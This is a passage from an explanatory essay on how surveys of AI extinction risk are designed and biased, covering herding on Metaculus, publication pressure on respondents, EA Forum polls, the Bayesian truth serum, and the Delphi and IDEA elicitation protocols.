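Readers' ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's emotional narrative had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. If their answers varied as much as they had at the start, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's two ratings would be more sensitive, but could still have missed an effect the size of the one at Harvard.

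Nobody in Field's survey saw how other respondents had answered, so it cannot measure a feedback effect. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues is more relevant, but a Delphi study normally shows everyone their peers' responses. Any revisions then include changes that people would have made anyway on a second look. If experts also exchange comments, the revisions combine the effect of the numbers with the effect of the reasons. To separate these effects, a study would have to randomly assign experts to see the numbers, the reasons, both or neither.

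### A forecast that is always on the screen

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people can usually see the community's current forecast before entering their own. This forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters might start from this number and adjust it based on what they know, or they might copy it, which is one form of herding.

Copying the community forecast is often a good way to be accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084. This score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, so 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Few individuals could expect to do much better by ignoring the community.

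Copied forecasts still make the combined forecast less informative. Suppose 41 people forecast independently, with a median of 10%, and another 60 then copy that median. The median stays at 10% but now appears to rest on 101 opinions. If new evidence moves all 41 original forecasters to 30%, the simple median will stay at 10% until enough of the copyists update their forecasts. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps, unless the copies are also recent.

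The evidence that this happens on questions about extinction is mostly anecdotal. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum user who distrusted Metaculus's figures says that their comment had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%. This is a good reason to doubt that the estimates are stable, but people who changed their estimates after reading the comment may have been persuaded by its argument rather than following the crowd.

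Large movements in the community forecast are also weak evidence that forecasters influenced each other. Between summer 2022 and July 2023, Metaculus's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%. Some forecasters may have raised their estimates because others had, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in that period, and forecasters working independently could have raised their estimates just as much.

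On some questions, Metaculus has hidden the community forecast for a while after opening, so the first forecasters had no median to copy. If later answers cluster much more tightly around the median once it appears, herding is a plausible explanation, but news can also bring forecasts together, and later forecasters may differ from earlier ones. Hiding the median from a random half of forecasters for as long as a question is open would be a much better test.

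### Following the same machine

Forecasters can also lose their independence by asking an AI system. Metaculus allows people in its competitions to use AI tools as long as their forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. Two people who never look at the community forecast could still end up with the same number because they consulted the same model, or different models that make the same mistakes.

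Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for correlated errors in the previous section (Spiro gives 1.3). Spiro reports that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, and describes the three models as a single oracle with some noise.

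That overstates the result, because forecasters make similar errors on yes-or-no questions whenever the outcome is hard to predict. For example, two people who know nothing about a set of questions, half of which will turn out "yes", might each independently write a number around 50%, typically within 10 points. Both would be about 50 points too low whenever the answer is "yes" and about 50 points too high whenever it is "no", so their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are uncorrelated. To show that the models share unusual biases, Spiro would need to compare them with individual people answering the same 568 questions.

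For surveys, it matters more whether forecasters have adopted the models' errors. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the community forecast at the end of October with the first one in February 2023 or later. The community tended to move towards the models' forecasts, but this could be because those forecasts tended to be on the right side and people learn more as an event approaches. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, Spiro estimated that the community rose by an extra 0.2 points when the models were 10 points above it. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.7, so there may have been no effect.

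This is fairly good evidence that AI models did not strongly influence experienced forecasters in early 2023, but not much evidence about anything else. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also collected the models' answers in 2025, two years after the Metaculus forecasts, so the test depends on ChatGPT having given similar answers in 2023. The models Spiro tested were much less accurate than the community, so good forecasters had little reason to follow them, and they would have more reason to follow better models.

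Another of Spiro's comparisons suggests that shared errors may come from learning from the same material. Before ChatGPT was released, people on Metaculus already tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models later did, particularly in technology. The comparison uses only five categories of question, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence, but it makes sense that models trained on what people write would pick up their mistakes. A forecaster who checks a hunch with such a model may then get agreement but no new information.

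### The link in ESPAI's invitation

Most AI researchers don't regularly use forecasting sites, but AI Impacts sent those it invited to its 2023 survey a link to earlier results. Anyone who followed the link could have learned that the median answer on extinction had been 5%. The median was 5% again in 2023, but that doesn't necessarily mean the link had no effect.

Moving towards a published median leaves the median where it was, so a stable median doesn't show that respondents ignored the earlier result. Suppose every respondent had read that result and moved a fifth of the way towards its median of 5%. Answers above 5% would have fallen but stayed above it, and answers below 5% would have risen but stayed below it. The median would still have been 5%, while the mean would have fallen from 15.7% in 2022 to 13.6%. In fact, the mean for that question was 16.2% in 2023.

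So there was probably no strong influence on everyone, but a strong influence on a few people would be undetectable. If one respondent in ten had followed the link and reacted in that way, the mean would have dropped by only 0.2 points. The arrival of ChatGPT between the two waves may also have raised estimates and hidden a larger drop.

AI Impacts could remove the link to the earlier results from every invitation, then show those results to a random half of the people who have started the survey. It would learn less by leaving the link out of a random half of the invitations, because that might change who takes part as well as what they answer.

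## Do respondents answer honestly when the results will be published?

Even if AI Impacts removed the link to its earlier results, the researchers it invites would know that newspapers were likely to report its next results. That alone can cause a publication effect, in which some may exaggerate the risk to raise the alarm and others may play it down to protect their field from ridicule.

Someone who only wants to avoid looking extreme might give a higher or lower estimate than they believe, depending on the audience they have in mind. An estimate of 0.1% stands out on a forum about AI risk, while 50% might stand out at a machine-learning conference.

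Because these motives push answers in opposite directions, a plausible average doesn't show that people were honest. The forum's skewed survey had 240 worried respondents who believed 30% and 160 calm ones who believed 5%. Suppose 40 of the worried respondents write 60% to raise the alarm, and another 80 write 15% to seem moderate. The mean is still 20%, although 120 of the 400 respondents misreported their beliefs. The median falls from 30% to 15% because 240 answers are now at or below 15%, and raising the other 40 from 30% to 60% doesn't offset this.

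Anonymity removes only some of these motives. Respondents who can't be identified have no personal embarrassment to avoid, but they can still exaggerate to help a campaign or lower an answer to protect the community, and such answers affect the results just as much as they would in a named survey. One such answer has little effect in a large survey. If a forum member writes 100% instead of 30%, the mean of 400 answers rises by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the mean of 44 answers would rise by 1.6.

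### A survey of people who work on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a survey of about that size. It went to roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 answered (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

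Bensinger removed respondents' names from the published spreadsheet, so their identities were hidden from readers but not from Bensinger. Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk from AI was high, and warned that either fact might have led some respondents to lean towards high answers. Some had also been following the forum argument about AI risk that prompted the survey.

Respondents could say where they worked, and 17 of the 44 did not. Those 17 had a mean answer of 45% to the second question, compared with 28% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. Perhaps people with high estimates were reluctant to have them linked to their employers. But the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80%, and 12 other MIRI staff were on the mailing list. If five or six of those 12 answered without naming their employer, and gave similar estimates, they would account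 for the whole difference.

In the discussion of the results, a forum user described feeling pressure in the other direction. Twice, when talking with people who might find high probabilities off-putting, they had noticed themselves unintentionally giving unusually low ones. They had also answered an earlier survey of AI risk researchers truthfully but uneasily, even though they thought it was anonymous. They were giving 65% to things they expected many respected colleagues to put at 10%, and felt that their answers might make them or the community look weird.

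Bensinger suggested several reasons why pessimists might keep quiet in public. Calling a risk likely can make them sound like doomsday prophets, while people who call it unlikely but worth attention sound like sober scientists. Pessimists may also fear causing a panic or being accused of it, or may not want to spend time answering objections.

This testimony shows that at least one respondent felt the pressure and that the organiser found it plausible, but not how much such pressure changes an average. Another user, who kept a database of published estimates, doubted that this pressure explained the survey's high figures. If people hide high estimates only when their names are attached, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower numbers than Bensinger's.

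One of them, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, had 75 respondents and came out soon afterwards. It asked a broader question about existential catastrophe from AI, which should have raised the answers, but its mean was 23% and its median 10%. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents also chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The two surveys differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether publishing the results raised or lowered the answers.

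Two days after the survey closed, Bensinger published a post that described the method but withheld the results, and invited readers to predict the answers. In the comments, one reader predicted a mean of 14% on the first question and another predicted 18%, well below the actual 30%. Bensinger's own prediction was too high. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the first question. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. The readers' forecasts and the survey answers could not have influenced each other, because readers made their forecasts after the survey had closed and before they could see the data. Bensinger's prediction could have influenced some respondents, because Bensinger had quoted it in the forum argument that prompted the survey. Withholding the data for a few days did nothing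 about respondents who had shaded their answers because they knew the results would be published.

### Polls that show who voted

The Effective Altruism Forum makes responses much more public. Since July 2024 it has run "debate weeks", in which logged-in users drag their profile picture along a scale from disagreement to agreement with a statement, and everyone can see where each user has placed theirs. The first statement was that the welfare of AI systems should be a priority for effective altruists.

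In the AI welfare debate, users had to click "view results" to see the other votes, so that people who wanted to vote without being influenced could do so (Tremlett, *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*, 2024). The second debate, held in October on animal welfare and global health, worked much the same way. Anyone could press a button to reveal the distribution before voting (Tremlett, *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*, 2024).

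A careful user can give an independent first answer, but the published total mixes those answers with votes from people who looked at the results first. In the polls that users can now add to their own posts, hiding the distribution wouldn't be enough to keep answers independent. *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* explains that when voters leave a comment, it appears under the post with a percentage showing how strongly they voted, so anyone who reads the comments before voting will see some of the answers.

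Users know that their own votes will be visible, even if they never look at anyone else's. In October, the philosopher Richard Chappell felt slightly uncomfortable about taking a position on the animal welfare side. In *Richard Y Chappell's Quick takes*, Chappell put this down to feeling more at home among people who work on global health, and worried that the vote might serve as a declaration of loyalty. Chappell took the position anyway. Like the story about the 65% estimate, this is one person's account, but it describes a pressure that can affect people with moderate opinions too, because their votes can also look like taking sides.

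The votes can also have practical consequences. Tremlett's *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (2024) mentions that an organisation asked for the list of votes from the first debate to help with its fundraising. The forum gave it only what was already public. However, of the more than 558 people who voted, 53 moved their vote by at least a quarter of the scale during the week, so displaying their names did not stop people from visibly changing their minds, though more might have done so in private.

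When the forum let users make their own polls, a reader asked for an option to vote anonymously. Will Howard replied that he thought people took their votes more seriously when others could see them, and that he saw the polls more as a way to get individuals to state a position than as a tool for adding up preferences (Tremlett and Howard 2025, *DIY debate week*). He expected people to choose an anonymous option just because it took less effort. Anyone who really wanted privacy could create an anonymous account.

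Naming voters is reasonable in a debate because they can then explain their votes, which matters when a position on a scale is ambiguous. In March 2026 the forum debated a statement from Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), that if AGI goes well for humans, it will probably go well for animals. One voter chose 0% agreement but explained that they meant only that nobody should assume this, not that animals would fare badly. Readers of an anonymous chart would have taken this voter for a pessimist.

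Named votes are a worse way to estimate what members privately believe, but these polls can't show how much worse. The announcement of the first version said that votes carried names, although Howard remembered it as anonymous. An anonymous version would have allowed a rough comparison. The forum could measure the effect by giving a random half of its users a confidential version of the same poll. If the two halves' averages differed, names would be the likely reason, provided that about the same share of each half voted.

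Visible totals also encourage tactical voting when a vote decides something. In the forum's vote on how to divide a donation fund, users could watch a leaderboard as the votes came in, and *Donation Election 2025* (2025) told them that they did not have to rank the candidates in their true order of preference. Organisers of a belief survey would never tell respondents to misreport their beliefs, but a respondent who cares about the headline result has a similar reason to do so.

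### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Organisers could also reward respondents for honesty. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to do this when no one can check the answer, as with a question about extinction. In his method, which he called the Bayesian truth serum, respondents choose an answer and predict what percentage of people will choose each option. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

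Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, give the formulas. The first part of the score depends on a respondent's own answer:

information score = ln(share who gave that answer ÷ average share predicted for it)

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* predictions together and takes the *n*th root. The second part rewards good predictions. If *xₖ* is the actual share who chose option *k*, and *yₖ* is the share that the respondent predicted, then:

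prediction score = α × Σ xₖ × ln(yₖ ÷ xₖ)

The organisers choose α, which sets how much predictions count. A perfect prediction scores 0, and any other scores less.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a large forum asks its members whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. Before considering their own views, all members think the forum is equally likely to be worried, in which case 60% would truthfully say yes, or calm, in which case 20% would. A member who believes "yes" has a 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, chance of being in a worried forum, and so predicts that 50% will say yes. By the same reasoning, a member who believes "no" puts the chance of a worried forum at a third and predicts that 33% will say yes.

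If everyone answers honestly in the worried forum, 60% say yes, and the geometric mean of the predictions is 42.5%. "Yes" is surprisingly common and scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.425), or 0.34. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Answer | Score if the forum is worried | Score if the forum is calm | Expected score for someone who believes "yes" | Expected score for someone who believes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
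| "Yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of member expect to do better by telling the truth. For the worried member, this only requires that holding the view makes them expect it to be more common than other people predict. They don't need to know which forum this is or that "yes" will win.

The argument assumes that members start with the same expectations about the group, care about their score, and believe that the others will be honest. It also requires many members, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a major drawback. However, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec also gave a formula for groups as small as three.

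A community that reads its own surveys could easily violate the first assumption. AE Studio's respondents overestimated the ratings that effective altruists gave AI risk as a cause. Someone who had read that result could expect low ratings to be surprisingly common in the next survey, and could earn more by giving a low rating, whatever they believed.

The incentive is also weak compared with the motives it has to overcome. In the example, a worried member expects to lose 0.3 points by lying, or $3 if the forum paid $10 a point. That might be enough to get an honest answer from someone who is mildly embarrassed or can't be bothered to think, but someone who believes the right headline could help prevent extinction would gladly give it up.

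Early experiments were encouraging. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and the scores heavily penalised people who claimed to know them. Paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Neville and Williams also cite large experiments with favourable results that used coin flips and dice, where researchers know how often each outcome should come up. Results were less consistent when people stated what they would pay for goods. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes a study in which the method removed hypothetical bias for only one of the goods.

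The results for opinions are worse. In *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) found no significant difference between the answers of people scored with the serum and those of people given no incentive. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes a person's own, which would mean that the serum itself creates a framing effect.

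Neville and Williams then tested socially undesirable statements on 877 people. One group received ordinary payment. The other two were told that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top half would earn a bonus of up to £1. One of these two groups got part of its bonus midway, to show that the researchers really paid. All three groups made predictions. The groups offered a bonus admitted to fewer undesirable views than the group on ordinary payment, although they should have admitted to more if the serum worked. The early payment made no significant difference.

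Neville and Williams conclude that the method is in serious doubt. One possible defence is that people who tick boxes at random will "agree" with some nasty statements, so a bonus that made them pay attention could lower agreement and improve the data. The experiment had no attention checks that would settle this. Still, organisers of an AI survey have little reason to expect much from the serum. None of these experiments tested the harder case, where respondents have a political reason to shade their answers.

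### Hiding an answer in a list

A list experiment protects respondents without paying them or asking for predictions. The organisers randomly split the sample in two. One half sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI will probably cause human extinction". If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.6, about 20% of people hold the sensitive view, and no one has had to admit to it. (Anyone who answers "four" has given themselves away, so organisers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.)

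This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group, and counts that typically vary by 0.9, the 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of 2.5 points. The method also assumes that adding a fourth statement doesn't change how people count the other three. It suits a large survey in which people might be embarrassed by their views, but it would be useless for a group as small as the 59 people who answered at the Summit on Existential Security. It also can't stop a campaigner from adding one to their count.

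### Philosophers before and after publication

Philosophers are one of the few professions to have surveyed themselves, published the results and then repeated the survey. For the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 1,972 members of 99 leading philosophy departments to give their views on 30 classic disputes, such as whether God exists and whether free will is compatible with determinism. Of those invited, 931 answered. In a companion survey run at the same time, people predicted the results. Philosophers were quite inaccurate about what their colleagues believed, so the published results gave them new information.

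Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, when 1,785 of 7,685 philosophers answered. If people had moved towards the majority after reading the first results, views that were already popular should have gained support. The table shows the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards some of these views.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism | 75% | 72% |
| Atheism | 73% | 67% |
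| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| The mind is physical | 57% | 52% |
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |

Only moral realism gained support, which is hard to reconcile with a strong pull towards the majority. But the second survey covered many more departments, had half the response rate and let people endorse several options at once. Atheism may have lost support because the added departments employed more religious philosophers. A pull as small as the one in the American experiment on policy polls could also be present without being visible in these figures.

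The companion survey allows a sharper test of whether publication changed minds. If it did, the views that gained most by 2020 should be those that had proved more popular in 2009 than philosophers had predicted, whether or not they had a majority. A philosopher who already expected 73% of colleagues to be atheists, for example, would have learned nothing from the chart. The best comparison would follow the same people through both surveys, so that new departments and new appointments could not produce the pattern.

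Even a clear result would be better evidence about feedback than about honesty, because many philosophers had already defended their answers in print, and no government was going to act on the percentage who believed in moral realism. A researcher who answers a question about extinction, by contrast, may expect the number to appear in a newspaper and then in a speech about regulation.

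## How should a survey be designed to find the truth?

People can answer honestly and still be wrong. If they compare answers, they can correct some of each other's mistakes, but after that nobody can find out what each of them would have said alone. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began working on a way to get both independent answers and corrected ones. They asked people in private, showed them a summary of the answers, and then asked again.

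### The Delphi method

RAND's procedure became known as the Delphi method, and *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical version. A facilitator privately asks each panellist which issues matter and turns the replies into a questionnaire, which the panellists fill in alone. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Panellists outside that range may have to give their reasons, which the others read without knowing who wrote them. Everyone then answers again, and the process repeats until the answers change little, usually within three rounds. The average of the last round becomes the group's answer.

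Anonymity is meant to stop people from following whoever talks most. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion in ten experiments where students gave about 13,000 answers to factual questions. Discussion usually made a group's estimates less accurate, and anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate.

Rowe and Wright found 16 later studies that compared Delphi with averaging the answers of people who never interacted. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two, and about the same in two. It also usually beat ordinary meetings, though an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured procedures.

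Those results don't show that seeing the group's answer helps, because people may improve just by thinking again. In some experiments, a control group that answered repeatedly without feedback did as well as the Delphi groups, or better. Most of these experiments gave the Delphi groups only a mean or a median. In 1996, Rowe and Wright gave some people averages, others only reasons, and the rest nothing. Those who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their accuracy improved most. A forum that publishes a chart without arguments is therefore using the weaker kind of feedback.

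Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Later studies have answered part of that criticism, but they can't answer it for questions about extinction. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey found that answers usually converge, mostly between the first and second rounds, and become more accurate on questions where accuracy can be checked. A Delphi panel on extinction would probably converge too, but nobody could check whether its answers had become more accurate.

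### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. It keeps Delphi's private answers but lets people talk between rounds. The letters stand for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it:

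1. The organisers recruit 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds and go through the questions with them on a call.
2. Each person investigates alone, then gives the lowest plausible answer, the highest, and a best guess. The best guess comes last so that people don't anchor on it. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range.
3. An analyst converts the ranges to the same level of confidence. If someone's best guess is 10 and they are 60% sure that the answer is between 4 and 16, the analyst stretches each side by 80/60 to get an 80% range of 2 to 18.
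4. Everyone sees a graph of the answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true answer high or low, and clears up disagreements about what the question means. Nobody has to reach a consensus.
5. Everyone gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these.

Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background information until participants have made their first estimates, because people anchor on it too. ESPAI's 2023 invitation, however, linked to earlier results.

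Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the procedure with questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would be known within months. Seventy-six people in eight groups gave first estimates, and 58 stayed for the second round. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, a survey team would count per two-minute tow. In one group, all but one person guessed 0.5 or less, but the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their guesses and the mean fell to 0.32. The correct answer was 0.14. One participant in the study had written 60 and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion.

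Most improvements were smaller. Of the 44 people who changed any of their best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall. For the typical person, two-thirds of the changes were improvements. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate, and the share of the groups' 80% ranges that contained the truth rose from 69% to 77%. There was little sign of people rushing to agree, since the typical participant changed their best guess on only three of the 13 questions that resolved.

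Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so some of these gains might have come just from people reconsidering their answers. But someone who has misread a question can easily misread it again, and seeing other people's answers is a good way to discover the mistake.

The average of all 58 people was no more accurate than the average of a typical group of five to nine, roughly as the formula for correlated errors predicts. A panel looking for the truth can therefore be much smaller than a survey describing a profession, and it doesn't need to be representative. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a recent study that used IDEA to examine AI and military technology, recruited some of its 33 participants through other participants. That would be a serious flaw in an opinion poll, but it matters less when the aim is to collect good ideas.

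### Should better forecasters count for more?

Rowe and Wright recommend giving every panellist's answer equal weight. The main alternative is to weight people by their performance on test questions. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts give ranges for quantities that the analysts already know or soon will. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 expert studies in which weighting by performance improved the groups' judgements.

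Testing respondents is a better way to judge their accuracy than relying on their credentials. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted how accurate people were.

A short test can give the wrong person more weight, though. Suppose one expert's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and an overconfident colleague's contain it only 50% of the time. On a ten-question test, the colleague will score at least as well as the expert about one time in nine.

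Testing how well people judge small probabilities takes far more questions. For example, an expert might give 1% to each of 100 unrelated events that really have a 3% chance. About one time in five, at most one of the events will happen, and the expert will look well calibrated despite being wrong by a factor of three.

Weighting forecasters by their test scores has a worse problem when the subject is extinction, because the test has to be about something else. In the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk. The choice of test questions would also determine which group got more weight, because the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress but not overall. The experts' final median for extinction from AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The weighted average would be 2.3% if the experts counted three times as much,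 and 1.0% if the superforecasters did.

Organisers can reasonably publish a weighted figure as a forecast, alongside an unweighted one. But a figure for what a profession believes has to count everyone equally, including people who do badly on tests.

### A complete design for an AI risk survey

A survey can describe a group and let its members learn from each other if it does both in the right order. Suppose an organisation has a list of 12,000 AI researchers, compiled under a rule that anyone can check without knowing their beliefs. It invites 4,000 of them, chosen at random, to a survey on "the future of AI" and offers each $50. The invitation doesn't mention risk or link to earlier results. If 15% reply, as in ESPAI's 2023 wave, the survey has 600 respondents.

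Before sending the survey, the organisers show the questions to people who disagree about AI risk. Survey designers often skip this step. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. In the survey, all respondents read the same examples of rare events, then a randomly chosen half give the chance of extinction as a percentage and the other half give it as "1 in X".

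Everyone answers once and cannot go back to change their answer. After the round closes, the organisers calculate the median and invite all 600 to return. Once a returning respondent opens the second questionnaire, the software randomly assigns them to see the median or not, so seeing it can't affect who comes back. All returning respondents see their own first answer and then answer again.

Meanwhile, the organisers randomly choose 200 of the 3,400 people who never replied and offer them $250 for a few minutes of their time. If 120 accept, the organisers can estimate the mean for everyone they invited by giving the original respondents a weight of 15% and the follow-up group a weight of 85%. If answers have a standard deviation of 24 points, the margin of error is about 3.7 points either way. The margin calculated from the 600 original answers alone would be smaller, at 1.9 points, because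 it doesn't account for nonresponse.

The follow-up is the step most likely to fail. Müller and Bostrom's brought in only three answers, and offering $100 didn't help AI Impacts. Even if 120 of the 200 accept, the other 80 represent about a third of everyone invited. If their answers would have averaged ten points lower than those of the 120, the estimate would still be 3.4 points too high.

| Step | What it removes or measures | Main cost |
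|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a list | Removes the bias from where organisers post a link | Says nothing about people who are not on the list |
| Neutral invitation with equal pay | Removes some nonresponse bias, but nobody knows how much | $30,000 |
| Follow-up of nonrespondents | Measures nonresponse bias and corrects part of it | $30,000 and a wider margin of error |
| Randomised wording | Measures framing effects, but doesn't show which wording is best | Halves the sample for each wording |
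| First answers before any chart | Removes feedback from the current wave, but not memories of earlier ones | Delays the results |
| Chart for a random half | Measures the feedback effect | About $23,000 for a second round |
| Both rounds published with denominators | Removes nothing, but lets readers see who is missing | Makes the results harder to summarise |
| Fresh respondents in each wave | Removes the effect of having taken part before, but not of news coverage | Part of the list must go uninvited each year |

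Reporting how many people answered each question is most important when respondents choose which questions to answer. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which areas of AI safety and security work were most promising. It invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written key papers, and 53 answered. Respondents rated the fields they knew, which is sensible but may favour areas whose specialists think highly of their own work. The top-ranked area scored a perfect 5 for importance, but from only three people. Readers can see how weak that evidence is because the paper prints the number of ratings beside each score.

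The fresh respondents are people on the list whom the organisers have not invited before. ESPAI tries to invite everyone who qualifies, so it has nobody to save for a later wave. If returning and fresh respondents give different answers in the same wave, taking part may have changed people's views, or people with certain views may be more willing to come back.

None of these steps removes the publication effect. The organisers could remind a random half of respondents that newspapers will report the results, but that would measure only the effect of the reminder, since the others may expect coverage anyway. Paying respondents according to the Bayesian truth serum scoring rule is unlikely to solve the problem either.

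### How many people it takes

Suppose the organisers want to detect a feedback effect of five percentage points by comparing the second answers of people who saw the chart with those of people who didn't. The number they need in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the effect the survey is meant to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With σ at 24 and δ at 5, the survey needs about 360 people in each group.

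Most of the variation in those answers has nothing to do with the chart. Some people thought extinction likely before the survey began and others didn't. Because the organisers have everyone's first answer, they can predict each second answer from it and compare only what is left over. If first and second answers have a correlation of *r* within each group, the required number falls to:

n × (1 − r²)

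The survey needs about 270 people in each group if the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.5, 130 if it is 0.8, and 69 if it is 0.9. The correlation is probably high, because many people repeat their first answer. In the AI Impacts poll that showed people arguments about AI risk, 65% gave the same answer twice.

If about a quarter of the 600 respondents don't return, as in the reef study, each group will have about 228 people. That is enough to detect a five-point effect if the correlation is at least 0.6. The wording experiment has 300 people per version but only one answer from each, so it would often miss a gap of less than 5.5 points.

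A comparison of averages can also miss a large feedback effect, because the mean stays the same when everyone moves towards it. That is one reason to show the median. With answers like ESPAI's in 2023, if people moved a fifth of the way to the median, the mean would fall by 2.2 points. Detecting that drop would take about 650 people in each group, even at a correlation of 0.8. The organisers should therefore also check whether people who saw the median moved towards it more than people who didn't.

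### A panel and a forum answer the same questions

In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (June 2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on disputed statements about AI. The three work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, and hoped the votes would help them decide what to work on.

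Readers soon began arguing about what the statements meant. One statement was that robust alignment requires work during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Brazilek explained that "disagree" covered both people who thought later training would be enough and people who thought alignment needed a completely new approach. The chart would put these groups in the same place, though they have very different views of how hard the problem is.

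The next set of polls came closer to the design above. CaML first put 14 statements to a panel of researchers, who answered in private, then put the same statements and a fifteenth to a forum vote. It promised a report comparing the two groups and has since published it as *What is the alignment community thinking*. The report covers 14 panellists and 1,444 forum votes, an average of 96 per statement.

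The biggest gap concerned s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel leaned towards agreeing that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI is more important than work on existential risk (+1.2). The forum leaned equally far towards disagreeing (−1.2). With so few panellists, chance alone would produce a gap this large on a given statement perhaps one time in 50, and on at least one of the 14 statements roughly one time in five.

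If the gap is real, the choice of panellists could explain it. A reader, Howie Lempel, estimated that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two more had a strong focus on suffering. If those seven averaged +3.6 and the other seven agreed with the forum, the panel's average would be exactly +1.2. CaML accepted the criticism, and the forum version of the report now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks. The LessWrong copy omits this description, although both versions warn that the panel may be unrepresentative.

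The panellists voted privately, while the forum's polls were public. The two groups also read slightly different questions, because CaML added clarifications for the forum after hearing from the panel. So a gap between their answers can't show how expertise affects opinions. CaML could have learned more by giving both groups the final wording and letting a random half of the forum's voters answer confidentially.

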